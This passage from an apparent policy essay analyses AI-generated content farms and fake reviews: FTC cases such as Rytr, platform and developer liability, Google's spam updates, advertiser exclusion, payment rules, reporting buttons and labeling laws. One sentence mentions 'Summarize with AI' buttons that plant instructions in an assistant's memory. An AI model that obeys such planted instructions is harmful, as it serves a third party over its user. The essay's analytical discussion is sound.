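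The maximum civil penalty under the FTC's fake review rule is over $53,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). If a fake review brings in $20, even a 1 in 2,650 chance of paying that maximum would cancel the expected gain. But the FTC didn't announce a case under the rule until April 2026, about 18 months after the rule took effect. It alleged that the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly made children taller, offered customers incentives for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones.

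In May 2026, the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner. Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme* reports that the complaint alleges more than 15,000 fictitious business profiles on Google Search and Google Maps. The FTC also alleges that the company posted invented five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers, and sometimes sent unqualified technicians or none at all.

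If the allegations are true, holding the user responsible works well in this case because one company created the profiles and made money from them. It works less well against thousands of small sellers, many of them abroad, because a seller who expects never to be found has little reason to fear a $53,000 penalty.

### The Rytr case

The FTC also tried to hold a toolmaker responsible. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with 43 kinds of template, including emails, blog posts and story plots. In April 2021 it added one for testimonials and reviews. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, subscribers entered a few words, chose a tone such as "funny" or "worried", and received up to three drafts. Someone who typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo" got a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

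Rytr generated unlimited text for $29 a month. In December 2022, one subscriber produced more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches, over 1,200 a day. At the monthly price, each review would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. Another subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. According to the complaint, 630 subscribers generated more than 100 reviews each, including 114 with more than 1,000 and 24 with more than 10,000. Together, these figures imply at least 480,000 reviews.

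| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 25, 2024 | The FTC publishes its complaint and a proposed settlement |
| November 4, 2024 | The period for public comments ends |
| December 16, 2024 | The FTC approves the final order, which it announces two days later |
| December 22, 2025 | The FTC sets the order aside |

The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive, and that offering unlimited fake reviews was unfair because it was likely to "pollute the marketplace". Rytr agreed to stop selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. The order was due to last 20 years and didn't include a fine.

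Consumer Reports (2024), the nonprofit product tester, supported the settlement because it thought the service would likely be used for misleading and fraudulent reviews and that the harm to consumers was foreseeable. Two of the five commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, dissented. In a statement printed with the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Holyoak pointed out that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the drafts. She also thought that a draft could help an honest reviewer. For example, a dog owner who reads in a draft that a shampoo reduces shedding might remember that their dog now sheds more, and correct it.

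Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, also opposed holding Rytr responsible for what its users might do. The FTC's later order quotes his warning that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, printers and typewriters.

By December 2025, Ferguson was chairman and the commission had only two members. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the FTC to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, the two commissioners set aside the Rytr order with the company's consent. They concluded in the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint hadn't described a violation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) and *Rytr*, a timeline by the watchdog group Truth in Advertising, confirm the date.

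The reversal lists at least three situations in which a supplier may be liable for customers' deception:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material that sellers then use on customers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The commissioners found that the complaint fit none of them. It showed that subscribers had generated thousands of reviews, but not that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone had used them unlawfully.

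Holyoak was right about the missing evidence. The FTC seems not to have matched any Rytr draft to a published review, though this might have been possible for some of the 39,200 reviews of replicas. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because a pencil maker can't see what its customers write, whereas Rytr's records showed one subscriber generating over 1,200 reviews a day, which few honest people need. A narrower order could have limited how many reviews each subscriber generated and left the drafting aid available to everyone else.

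No court decided the case, so neither the order nor its reversal settles whether other toolmakers can be liable. Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) reports that on the same day the FTC reversed its order against the review tool's maker, it sent its first warning letters under the fake-reviews rule to ten companies.

### What a model developer can foresee

The argument from foreseeable use also applies to companies like OpenAI and Google. They know that some customers will run content farms, they earn money from those customers, and they can change a default for millions of users. If a developer can prevent a harm at much lower cost than all the victims could, making the developer pay for the harm gives it a reason to prevent it.

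The argument for developer liability is weaker for a general model than for a template that only writes reviews. Almost any use of a general model is foreseeable, since somebody will try it. If developers were liable for all of these uses, they would refuse many ordinary requests, and the farms could move to open-weight models. Liability makes more sense when a developer has evidence about a particular customer, such as hundreds of articles a day under invented bylines.

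In March 2024, the FTC published a proposal to extend its rule against impersonation scams, which also made responsibility depend on knowledge. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* explains that the extended rule could apply to AI platforms that knowingly let a scammer impersonate someone. The law firm adds that it is hard to predict how the FTC would decide whether a company had "reason to know".

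A company that is liable only for what it actually knows can protect itself by not looking. A developer that monitors its accounts would collect evidence against itself that a careless competitor would not have. If companies are also liable for what they had reason to know, the competitor has less of an advantage, because it may be liable for ignoring obvious signs. A duty to monitor would reduce the advantage further, but users would lose some privacy.

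### Holding the reward designer responsible

Platforms decide what earns money. A content farm's operator responds to Discover's ranking, but Google chose that ranking and can change it. Google also earns money from ads on the pages, good or bad. In Alchian's story, whoever places the gasoline has more influence over the traffic than any driver. This is a strong argument for giving platforms most of the duty to prevent future harm, even if operators deserve more of the blame for their own false stories.

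Platforms can reply that they can't observe quality directly and operators will learn to game any formula. A search engine that had to pay for every bad result might demote thousands of small, honest sites to be safe. It would also have a legal reason to decide which news is good. A duty to take reasonable steps would avoid some of these problems, because a platform wouldn't be liable every time a farm got through.

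In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. If a content farm falsely accuses a supermarket of selling carcinogenic meat, the supermarket can sue the farm, but usually not the search engine that sent readers to the farm's site.

The protection doesn't cover material that a company helped create, so it may not cover an answer that the company's own chatbot writes. It also didn't protect LeadClick, which managed a network of affiliate marketers, some of whom promoted weight-loss products through fake news sites. LeadClick knew about the sites and could have stopped them, and in 2016 a federal appeals court held it liable for the deception. A middleman can therefore be responsible for a content farm, at least when the middleman knows about the lies and takes part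 in the scheme.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one court treated them as the platform's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. Other appeals courts have treated them as part of publishing other people's material.

US regulators are also considering new duties for platforms. On September 24, 2026, FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether its impersonation rule should address platforms' role in promoting scams. The agency is concerned that tools for optimizing ads let technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", according to Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*. In the notice, as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the FTC objects that platforms profit from this service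 whether or not the advertiser is legitimate. This is the reward-designer argument, but the FTC applies it here only to impersonation, a per-use harm.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year and take reasonable, proportionate steps to reduce them. The companies must consider how their recommendation and advertising systems contribute to these risks, and whether people are manipulating the service through fake or automated use. Independent auditors check compliance, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

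These duties suit emergent harm better than Section 230 does, because regulators can examine a whole service without first finding one illegal article or one guilty publisher. But the risks must fall into certain categories, such as illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, elections or public health. Content farms that push real journalism out of a feed might qualify, since the law mentions media pluralism, but a flood of repetitive recipes probably wouldn't. The platform also writes the first assessment of its own risks, and the words "reasonable" and "proportionate" leave room for argument about how much it must do.

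### Dividing liability by market share

Courts can also make each actor pay in proportion to its market share. Judith Sindell developed a tumor that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell couldn't find out which one had made the pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay according to its share of the market unless it could prove that it hadn't made those pills. A company with 20% of the market would owe $200,000 of a $1 million judgment.

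This approach deals with the replacement excuse. Each farm would pay only for its own share, so no court would have to decide whether the page would have been just as bad without that farm. An operator who doubled its output would pay about twice as much.

Market-share liability is hard to apply to content farms. The makers of the drug DES used the same formula, so it was fair to treat their pills as equally dangerous. In 1997, Pennsylvania's highest court refused to extend the idea to lead paint, partly because lead pigments differed. Articles differ from one another far more than pigments do. There is also no obvious way to measure a farm's share. A link farm can have thousands of sites but few readers, while a single popular publisher reaches millions of people. Developers of open-weight models have no records from which to calculate a share.

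Market-share liability also divides responsibility for what is already a legal wrong. Sindell accused the companies of selling a dangerous drug without adequate tests or warnings. If a thousand publishers each post accurate, lawful articles, courts have no liability to divide among them.

### The legal gap left by cumulative harm

Suppose each of the 23 million people who visited the most successful French AI news sites in April 2026 wasted one minute there. The total would be about 383,000 hours, or roughly 1,650 for each of the 232 sites in that study. Yet no reader would sue over one minute, and it would be hard to show which site was at fault.

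Small individual losses needn't prevent government action, since the FTC's policy on unfair practices has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. It is harder to connect the total harm to something a particular company did wrong. Rules against deception don't apply to a page that is accurate and doesn't hide its origin. The fake-reviews rule covers only reviews, testimonials and a few related practices. Competition law applied to RealPage's clients through the vendor they shared, but content farms needn't share a vendor or agree on anything.

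Courts have dealt with some older forms of cumulative harm. In *Woodyear v. Schaefer* (1881), a Maryland mill owner complained about a slaughterhouse that drained into a stream, and the court held that it was no defense that many others polluted the same stream. The court thus rejected something close to the replacement excuse, but the mill owner had a legal right to the water, and nobody has a similar right to uncluttered search results. A U.S. law limiting how many honest articles a person may publish would also face serious First Amendment objections.

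Google can demote repetitive pages without proving that anyone broke a law, but US law doesn't generally require it to do so. Labeling laws may help readers learn that AI wrote an article, but they don't limit how many such articles appear. The EU's systemic-risk duties come closest to addressing this problem because they apply to the company that controls the feed. But a regulator would still have to show that the clutter threatens something the law lists, such as media pluralism, not just that it wastes people's time.

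## Changing what platforms, advertisers and laws reward

In 2011, Google demoted content farms on a large scale for the first time. This was an ecosystem-level intervention, a change to payments, rankings, entry rules or law that alters the rewards for every actor at once. Such a change can target any part of the loop that produces harmful strategies: the reward signal, the number of attempts, the selection of attempts that earn rewards, or copying. Most measures tried so far target one of the first three.

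### Panda, 2011

The best-known content farm at the time was Demand Media, which ran the how-to site eHow. An analyst told Fortune (2011) that Demand's freelancers had written 2 million articles in a year. Their subjects included how to put on a Speedo. The company's revenue in 2010 was $253 million.

In *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), Google announced a ranking change, soon known as Panda, that noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. Panda lowered the rank of sites that copied from others or gave readers little of value. Advertisers still paid by the view, but low-quality pages got fewer views.

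The first version of Google's Panda update missed eHow, its most obvious target, while competitors such as Mahalo fell, according to data cited in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?* (Weintraub, 2011). In April 2011, Google extended Panda to English-language users worldwide and, in some clear cases, began to consider which sites people had blocked (Google, 2011).

Demand later reported a 20% fall in visits from search engines. According to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*, eHow's US audience shrank by about a third, from 70.5 million people in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013. Other things changed over that period, so Panda may not have caused the whole decline.

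Some farms adapted as Google wanted. Bdaily's *Google's content pruning* (2011) reported that Demand's chief executive had promised to replace user-generated material with longer, professionally written articles. Two years later, Search Engine Land found that other companies had changed their business models or closed. Better articles were expensive to write in 2011, so a farm had to choose between spending more and earning less. A language model can write a long, polished article for almost the same price as a short one, so a ranking change that favors length and polish would put much less pressure on a farm today.

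### Google's spam rules since 2024

Google's old rule against mass production applied to automated content. Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) replaced it with a rule on "scaled content abuse", which covers large numbers of pages made mainly to raise search rankings, whether people, software or both produced them. Examples in the current rules include AI-generated pages that add no value, translated or reworded copies, and multiple sites that hide the scale of an operation. Many of the French AI news sites closely match these examples. A business that uses AI to write useful pages doesn't break the rule.

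In April 2024, Google reported that its results contained 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content, compared with the 40% reduction it had expected. The reduction is large, but the figure comes from Google's own evaluations. It also combines the March changes with work that began in 2022, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new rule.

On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam rules also cover the AI-written answers in its search engine. According to PPC Land (2026), this extended existing rules without adding new ones. White text on a white background, for example, was already forbidden. Google's definition of spam now mentions attempts to manipulate AI responses, but only in Google Search. The rule probably doesn't cover the "Summarize with AI" buttons that plant instructions in an assistant's memory, because they don't need a search engine.

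Google enforces its rules partly through spam updates, which adjust its detection systems. It released these updates in March, June, August and September 2026, at shrinking intervals of 92, 55 and 37 days. Google's automatic systems and human reviewers also act between updates.

Delay matters because a farm pays for itself quickly. Suppose a site costs $200 to set up and earns $20 a day. If Google demotes it after 60 days, the operator has made a $1,000 profit, enough to build five more. The site loses money only if Google demotes it in less than ten days.

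### What the 2026 updates did

*The August 2026 spam update hit rankings 82% harder* (Fernandez, 2026) reports data on 100,000 US search terms from SE Ranking, a company that tracks search positions. Between August 17 and 22, 16.7% of the pages in the top ten fell out of the top 100, up from 9.2% in a comparable period in July. About 7 or 8 more pages in every 100 therefore dropped out than usual. SE Ranking didn't examine which sites the pages belonged to, so some of those sites may have been honest.

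GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) describes four sites that fell in Google's search rankings. One, which copied product listings from Amazon and added affiliate links and AI text, lost its rankings for over 14,000 searches. Another had more than 1.5 million pages, about 85% of them in a section generated from templates. It also had what looked like genuine user contributions, and those fell in the rankings too. These cases show what kinds of site can lose their rankings, but not how many similar sites kept theirs, because GSQi chose sites that had fallen.

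A site that Google has demoted can recover, usually months after its owner removes the spam. The chance of recovery gives an established business a reason to clean up, but an operator with a hundred cheap sites may prefer to abandon the one Google caught.

Peña de Luna (2026), an SEO specialist in Spain, decided how to measure the effect of the September update before seeing the results. *Google closes the November Core Update and announces the December one* covers 608 search terms for 18 projects, mostly clients' websites. On an average day during the update, the projects lost 6.8% of their top-ten positions, compared with 1.8% normally, but most of these positions soon returned.

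| | Comparison period | September update |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms in the top ten at the start | 377 | 391 |
| Still missing from the top ten three weeks later | 11 | 14 |
| New arrivals that stayed | 13 | 6 |

Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Judging by their descriptions, these projects don't appear to be content farms, so the result is weak evidence of how much spam Google removed. It is better evidence that the update did little lasting damage to ordinary businesses.

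Both studies relied on SE Ranking's tool, so their results need some caution. In November, the tool ranked one client's site as low as 41st for its main search term on days when its average position in Google's own records was between first and second. The problem seems to have begun in late October, after the two spam updates, but it still shows why a sudden drop in a tracking tool is weak evidence that a site has lost readers.

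### Borrowed reputations and the European exception

A website with a good reputation can rent space to other companies that want their pages to rank higher in Google's search results. A medical website might host another company's page about casinos, for example, because Google tends to assume that new pages match the quality of the rest of a site. Google's 2024 rules also prohibited this practice, and penalties removed the ranking advantage that made the space worth renting.

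Operators could respond by moving their pages. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explains that moving them to another established site may break the rule again, while moving them to a new domain with no reputation is far less likely to be a problem. On a new domain, the operator can keep publishing but no longer benefits from an established site's search ranking.

The rule also affected news publishers, many of which host coupons or product pages made with commercial partners. After they complained, the European Commission investigated Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. According to a report carried by Euronext, the Commission had found that Google was demoting publishers' sites and content when they included material from these partners.

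Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that from August 30, penalties under this rule would no longer affect searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). In those countries, Google may instead rank the rented section separately from the rest of the site, so that a casino page competes with other casino pages.

ITIF, a Washington think tank, presents the change as a cost of European regulation in *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026). But separate ranking could remove the borrowed advantage just as well, with less harm to a legitimate coupon page. The split allows a good natural experiment, in which someone could compare the results of the same French-language searches in Lyon, inside the area, and Geneva, outside it.

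### Keeping advertising money away

Advertisers can change what is rewarded by choosing where their ads run. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade group, studied 21 companies that spent $123 million on programmatic ads. In June 2023 it reported that 15% of the money and 21% of the ad views went to made-for-advertising sites. Its 2024 study put the share of spending at 6.2%.

Much of the remedy was as simple as listing the sites where a company's ads may not appear (an exclusion list) or the only sites where they may (an inclusion list). Some ad exchanges also stopped selling space on made-for-advertising sites. The drop from 15% to 6.2% is among the largest measured for this kind of intervention. However, the two groups of companies weren't identical, and companies that volunteer for a study of wasted advertising are probably more careful than most.

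When careful advertisers stop bidding for a farm's ad space, careless ones can also buy it for less. If this lowers the farm's income from $5 to $3 per thousand views, an article that costs $20 to write needs 6,667 views to break even instead of 4,000, but one that costs two cents needs 7 instead of 4. The average AI article in the earlier example would earn 30 cents instead of 50, still 15 times its cost. Advertisers would have to cut the farm's income by more than 96% to make the articles unprofitable.

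Partial exclusion therefore puts more pressure on articles that are expensive to produce than on cheap ones, if both earn the lower rate. Closing a farm's account with an ad company works much better, because all the farm's sites then stop earning money from that company.

Operators can also get around exclusion lists by opening new sites faster than anyone adds them. Inclusion lists prevent this, but they shut out a new local newspaper along with the new farms. Advertisers can't fully rely on a trusted name either. In 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Forbes had run a second version of its website, crowded with ads, while some advertisers thought they were buying space on the main one.

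### Payment rules on YouTube and Spotify

YouTube shares advertising income only with channels that have at least 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million views of short videos in 90 days. When it introduced the subscriber and viewing-hour requirements in 2018, YouTube said that 99% of the channels that would lose their income had earned less than $100 in the previous year. Nearly all of them therefore lost little money, but beginners now had to work longer before earning anything.

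YouTube also refuses to pay for mass-produced or repetitive videos. In July 2025 it renamed this rule its "inauthentic content" policy and clarified it. Creators may still use AI. YouTube described the change as a minor update to a long-standing rule, so there is no clean comparison of the platform with and without the rule. The rule also doesn't affect income from other sources, so a supplement seller who earns commissions, or a teacher who uses viral videos to advertise a course, can do without YouTube's money.

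In 2024, Spotify stopped paying royalties on songs with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. Someone who uploads 100,000 songs that get ten plays each now earns nothing from those million plays. The obvious way to adapt is to buy fake plays and concentrate them on fewer songs, which may make the fake plays easier to spot.

### A bonus for scarce content

Chaimanowong proposes a more precise payment rule for a platform where AI produces, say, too many pictures of Shiba Inus and too few of poodles. The platform can't tell which creators used AI, but it can see what each item earns, and high earnings suggest that the item is scarce.

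The platform chooses a threshold *v* and a bonus *w*. A creator whose item earns *V* then receives

*V* + *w* if *V* ≥ *v*, and *V* otherwise.

A creator who likes poodles will make one by hand if the extra income is worth the extra work. Raising that income changes what creators are rewarded for, and the platform doesn't need an AI detector.

However the platform sets the bonus, it can't restore the perfect match between content and demand that the model had before AI. Chaimanowong calls this result the "AI-slop" lemma. If content did match demand perfectly, every item would face the same competition and earn the same amount, so either all items would get the bonus or none would. Handmade items would then earn no more than AI items but cost more to make, so every creator would switch to AI. The content would then match the AI's output, which by assumption differs from demand, so the perfect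 match would not last.

The platform can still get close. The results below apply the paper's formulas to the earlier example, where the AI devotes only 15% of its output to a neglected half of viewers. Amounts of money are scaled so that perfectly matched content would bring the platform 0.85.

| | No bonus | Most profitable bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Share of content for the neglected half | 15% | 27% |
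| Items that viewers like, compared with before AI | 93% | 97% |
| Platform's revenue | 0.787 | 0.827 |
| Cost of bonuses | 0 | 0.027 |
| Platform's profit | 0.787 | 0.800 |

The bonus removes more than half of the damage and covers its own cost. But the neglected viewers get 27% of the content rather than their full 50%, because closing the rest of the gap would cost more than it earned. Nearly half of the bonuses also go to AI items that happened to suit the neglected taste, since the platform can't tell them apart.

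If the AI devotes 20% of its output to the neglected half, the platform profits most by paying no bonus and hosting only AI content. A platform may therefore stop paying for human work when AI gets somewhat better, even though its output is still far from matching what people want.

Chaimanowong also simulated ten periods in which each new AI model learned from the previous period's content. Viewers' tastes formed two groups, and without a bonus the content drifted toward the middle between them, where there were few viewers. The best bonus tested prevented this and raised the platform's total profit by almost 8%. A more generous bonus brought in slightly more revenue by the end, but paying for it used up most of the gain.

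These results depend on earnings reflecting what people value. In a feed full of clickbait, the highest-earning article may be a false story about banknotes. Publishers who try thousands of ideas would also collect bonuses. In the earlier example, 50 of a publisher's 50,000 articles earned $500 each. A $100 bonus for every article that earned over $400 would give that publisher another $5,000. The other 49,950 articles would get no bonus, but the publisher never expected them to earn anything.

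The best way for a platform to divide a fixed budget among creators depends on whose quality it cares about. Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, consider a platform that ranks creators by quality. Suppose it has $900 for ten creators. If it cares only about the quality of what users see, it should give the best creator all $900. If it cares about the average quality of all submissions, and each improvement takes more effort than the last, it should pay $100 to everyone except the worst. If it cares about both, the best rule pays the worst nothing and those in the middle equally, and may give the winner extra.

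Equal prizes would be risky in a market that a few operators can flood, because someone who owned 99 of 100 items would get at least 98 of the 99 prizes. The platform in this model can also see quality, which real platforms can't. Penalizing tricks instead is also risky, because it can lower quality in Immorlica and colleagues' model.

### Limits on who can enter, and how often

Upload limits are meant to reduce the number of attempts. In September 2023, Amazon limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new books a day. That allows 1,095 books a year, so the limit hardly affects honest authors or book farms, especially a farm with ten accounts. A stricter limit would help only if Amazon could tell that the ten accounts had one owner.

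Other institutions have set tighter limits. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted no more than six grant applications a year from each lead researcher, after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round. In October 2025 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review and been accepted at a journal or conference. AI had made such papers quick to write. The rule saves arXiv's moderators work, but it shifts some of that work to journals and delays useful surveys by unknown authors.

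A streaming service can also accept every upload and remove unwanted ones later. Spotify removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in 12 months, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026). Spotify has about 100 million songs, according to the same article, but the removed songs may not be part of that total. Removing songs doesn't stop people from uploading more, which costs almost nothing.

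Unlike lower ad rates, a publishing fee would put nearly all the pressure on cheap mass production. At $5 in ad revenue per thousand views, a $1 fee per article would raise the break-even point from 4 views to 204 for an article that costs two cents to produce, but only from 4,000 to 4,200 for one that costs $20. An idea that earns 50 cents on average would no longer be worth trying. One study that Chaimanowong reviews argues that platforms should charge for the use of AI, because otherwise low-quality creators will adopt it in large numbers and drive better ones away.

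The burden falls on people who don't publish for money, such as a retired teacher with 20 readers, who would pay the same dollar. The platform could return it after a month if nobody found a violation, much like the deposits that reduced exaggeration among Lei and colleagues' AI sellers. But someone would have to judge the violations, and a beginner without a credit card still couldn't take part.

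Identity checks create similar problems. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in February 2023 because of a flood of AI-written stories. Its editor, Neil Clarke, considered identity services but found that they didn't work in some parts of the world, and he wrote that requiring them would be like banning whole countries.

Small platforms have a further difficulty, because another company may set the reward for abusing them. When the link-sharing site Digg relaunched in test form, SEO spammers noticed that Google still gave weight to links from it, and they arrived within hours. Digg shut down its app in March 2026. A site can remove this reward by marking its links so that they pass on no ranking credit, but that deters spammers only if they notice and care.

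### Reporting buttons

In July 2026, LinkedIn began letting users report a post with the words "Seems like AI slop". 404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button* remarks on this wording, since LinkedIn could have just asked whether AI wrote the post. The button isn't meant to target a manager who uses AI to tidy up a post about a real experience. The reports help LinkedIn train the models that select posts for its feed, so the button affects which posts people see.

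More than a million people clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button in two weeks. The company's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, then reported that users were seeing 40% fewer posts that LinkedIn classified as slop than a few weeks earlier. This is a substantial drop, but LinkedIn took other steps at about the same time. According to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, the company had already begun to act against generic AI posts, automation tools and attention-bait videos. It also removed its own tool for rewriting posts with AI and improved its detection of bots. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that the company blocked billions of automated actions in the months before the button appeared.

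LinkedIn also made the measurement itself. Srinivasan said slop is hard to define and the definition changes. If writers learn to avoid the style the classifier recognizes, the number will fall even if the posts are just as empty. A fairer test would show the same posts to independent readers before and after the change.

A million users is less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered members, and they may have unusual tastes. Some could report a competitor, or mistake a non-native speaker's careful English for a chatbot's. A platform could reduce such errors by counting reports only when it has high confidence in them, as Google did with its blocking data in 2011.

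### Watermarks and labeling laws

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI tool adds to what it makes. Meta says the one in its image generator survives cropping, resizing and screenshots, but an edit or a screenshot can remove some other kinds, according to Chaimanowong's review. People who run an open-weight model can usually leave the watermark out. Even a perfect watermark would identify only the tool that made the content, not whether the content is true.

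China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 1, 2025. Companies that generate the content must add the labels, and platforms must check for the hidden ones. The rules also prohibit removing or forging labels. If a platform finds signs of AI but no label, it has to tell users that the content may be AI-generated. A platform can therefore catch some operators who leave out the label, depending on how well its detector works.

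Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Under a compromise lawmakers reached in May, companies whose AI generators were already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to their output. Businesses must disclose deepfakes they publish. They must also disclose AI-generated text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

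That exception protects a newspaper that uses AI carefully, but a content farm might qualify for it too. An employee who approved 500 articles in an eight-hour day would have about 58 seconds for each, and regulators would have to decide whether that counts as a review. A page of recipes may not need a label at all, because it probably doesn't concern the public interest.

Experiments suggest that "AI-generated" labels change readers' behavior only a little. In a study published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines with the label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, but the effect was a third as large as that of a label calling the headline false. The effect was the same whether the headline was true or false, and whether AI or a person had written it. An honest publisher therefore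 loses some trust by labeling accurate AI articles.

Labeling an argument as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some were told that an AI had written the argument, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, yet the arguments changed people's minds about equally in all three groups.

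A label on the article itself also comes too late to affect a content farm's income, since the reader has already seen the ad. A label can affect that income if it appears beside the headline in a feed, or if the platform uses it to decide what to show. Snapchat took the second approach in July 2026, when it announced that it would stop recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed. This penalizes good AI videos as much as bad ones. The rule also favors Snapchat's own AI tools by exempting videos edited with them.

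### Weighing the options

| Measure | Acts on | Best evidence | Honest people it can hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion in search | Selection | eHow's lost audience after 2011 | Contributors to a site that also hosts spam |
| Excluding sites from advertising | Reward | Fall in ANA members' spending on them | New and little-known publishers |
| Bonus for scarce content | Reward | A mathematical model and simulations | Few, though unpopular work gets nothing |
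| Upload limits and fees | Attempts | Mostly arithmetic | Beginners and people without money or documents |
| Reporting buttons | Selection | LinkedIn's own figures | People whose style resembles AI |
| Labels | Selection by readers | Randomized experiments, with small effects | Anyone who uses AI carefully and admits it |

The best-designed studies are on labels, and they mostly show weak effects. Demotion and advertising exclusion appear to have much larger effects, though the studies are weaker. Neither requires knowing whether AI wrote a page. Both penalize operators for what they publish or how they earn money, so they are less likely to harm careful AI users than labels or bans on AI content are.

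A system for demoting pages is expensive to develop but costs little to apply to each extra page. Advertisers can adopt an exclusion list cheaply and save money they were wasting. A small refundable deposit looks promising in theory because it deters the cheapest attempts most, but a platform would have to test how many honest newcomers it drives away.

Ad companies could get much of the same benefit without charging anyone by delaying payments to new sites. In the earlier example, the operator made $1,000 because Google took 60 days to demote the site. If the ad company held a new site's earnings for 90 days and canceled them when it confirmed a violation, the operator would lose the $200 spent setting up the site. Honest newcomers would wait three months for their first payment but would receive it in full.

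Platforms adopt such measures most readily when clutter costs them money. LinkedIn sells recruiting tools and subscriptions, which are worth less if members think nobody real is posting. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in July 2026 that the company's new image and video generators would "dramatically expand the universe of content" on its services. Google benefits from better results because they keep people searching, but it also earns money from ads on poor pages. It acted on Brown Brothers Media only after reporters had publicly described the network. Chaimanowong's review also mentions a model in which paying creators makes them better off but lowers the platform's profit. When reducing clutter would hurt a platform's income, the pressure to act has to come from outside, whether from advertisers, journalists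 or the EU's systemic-risk duties.
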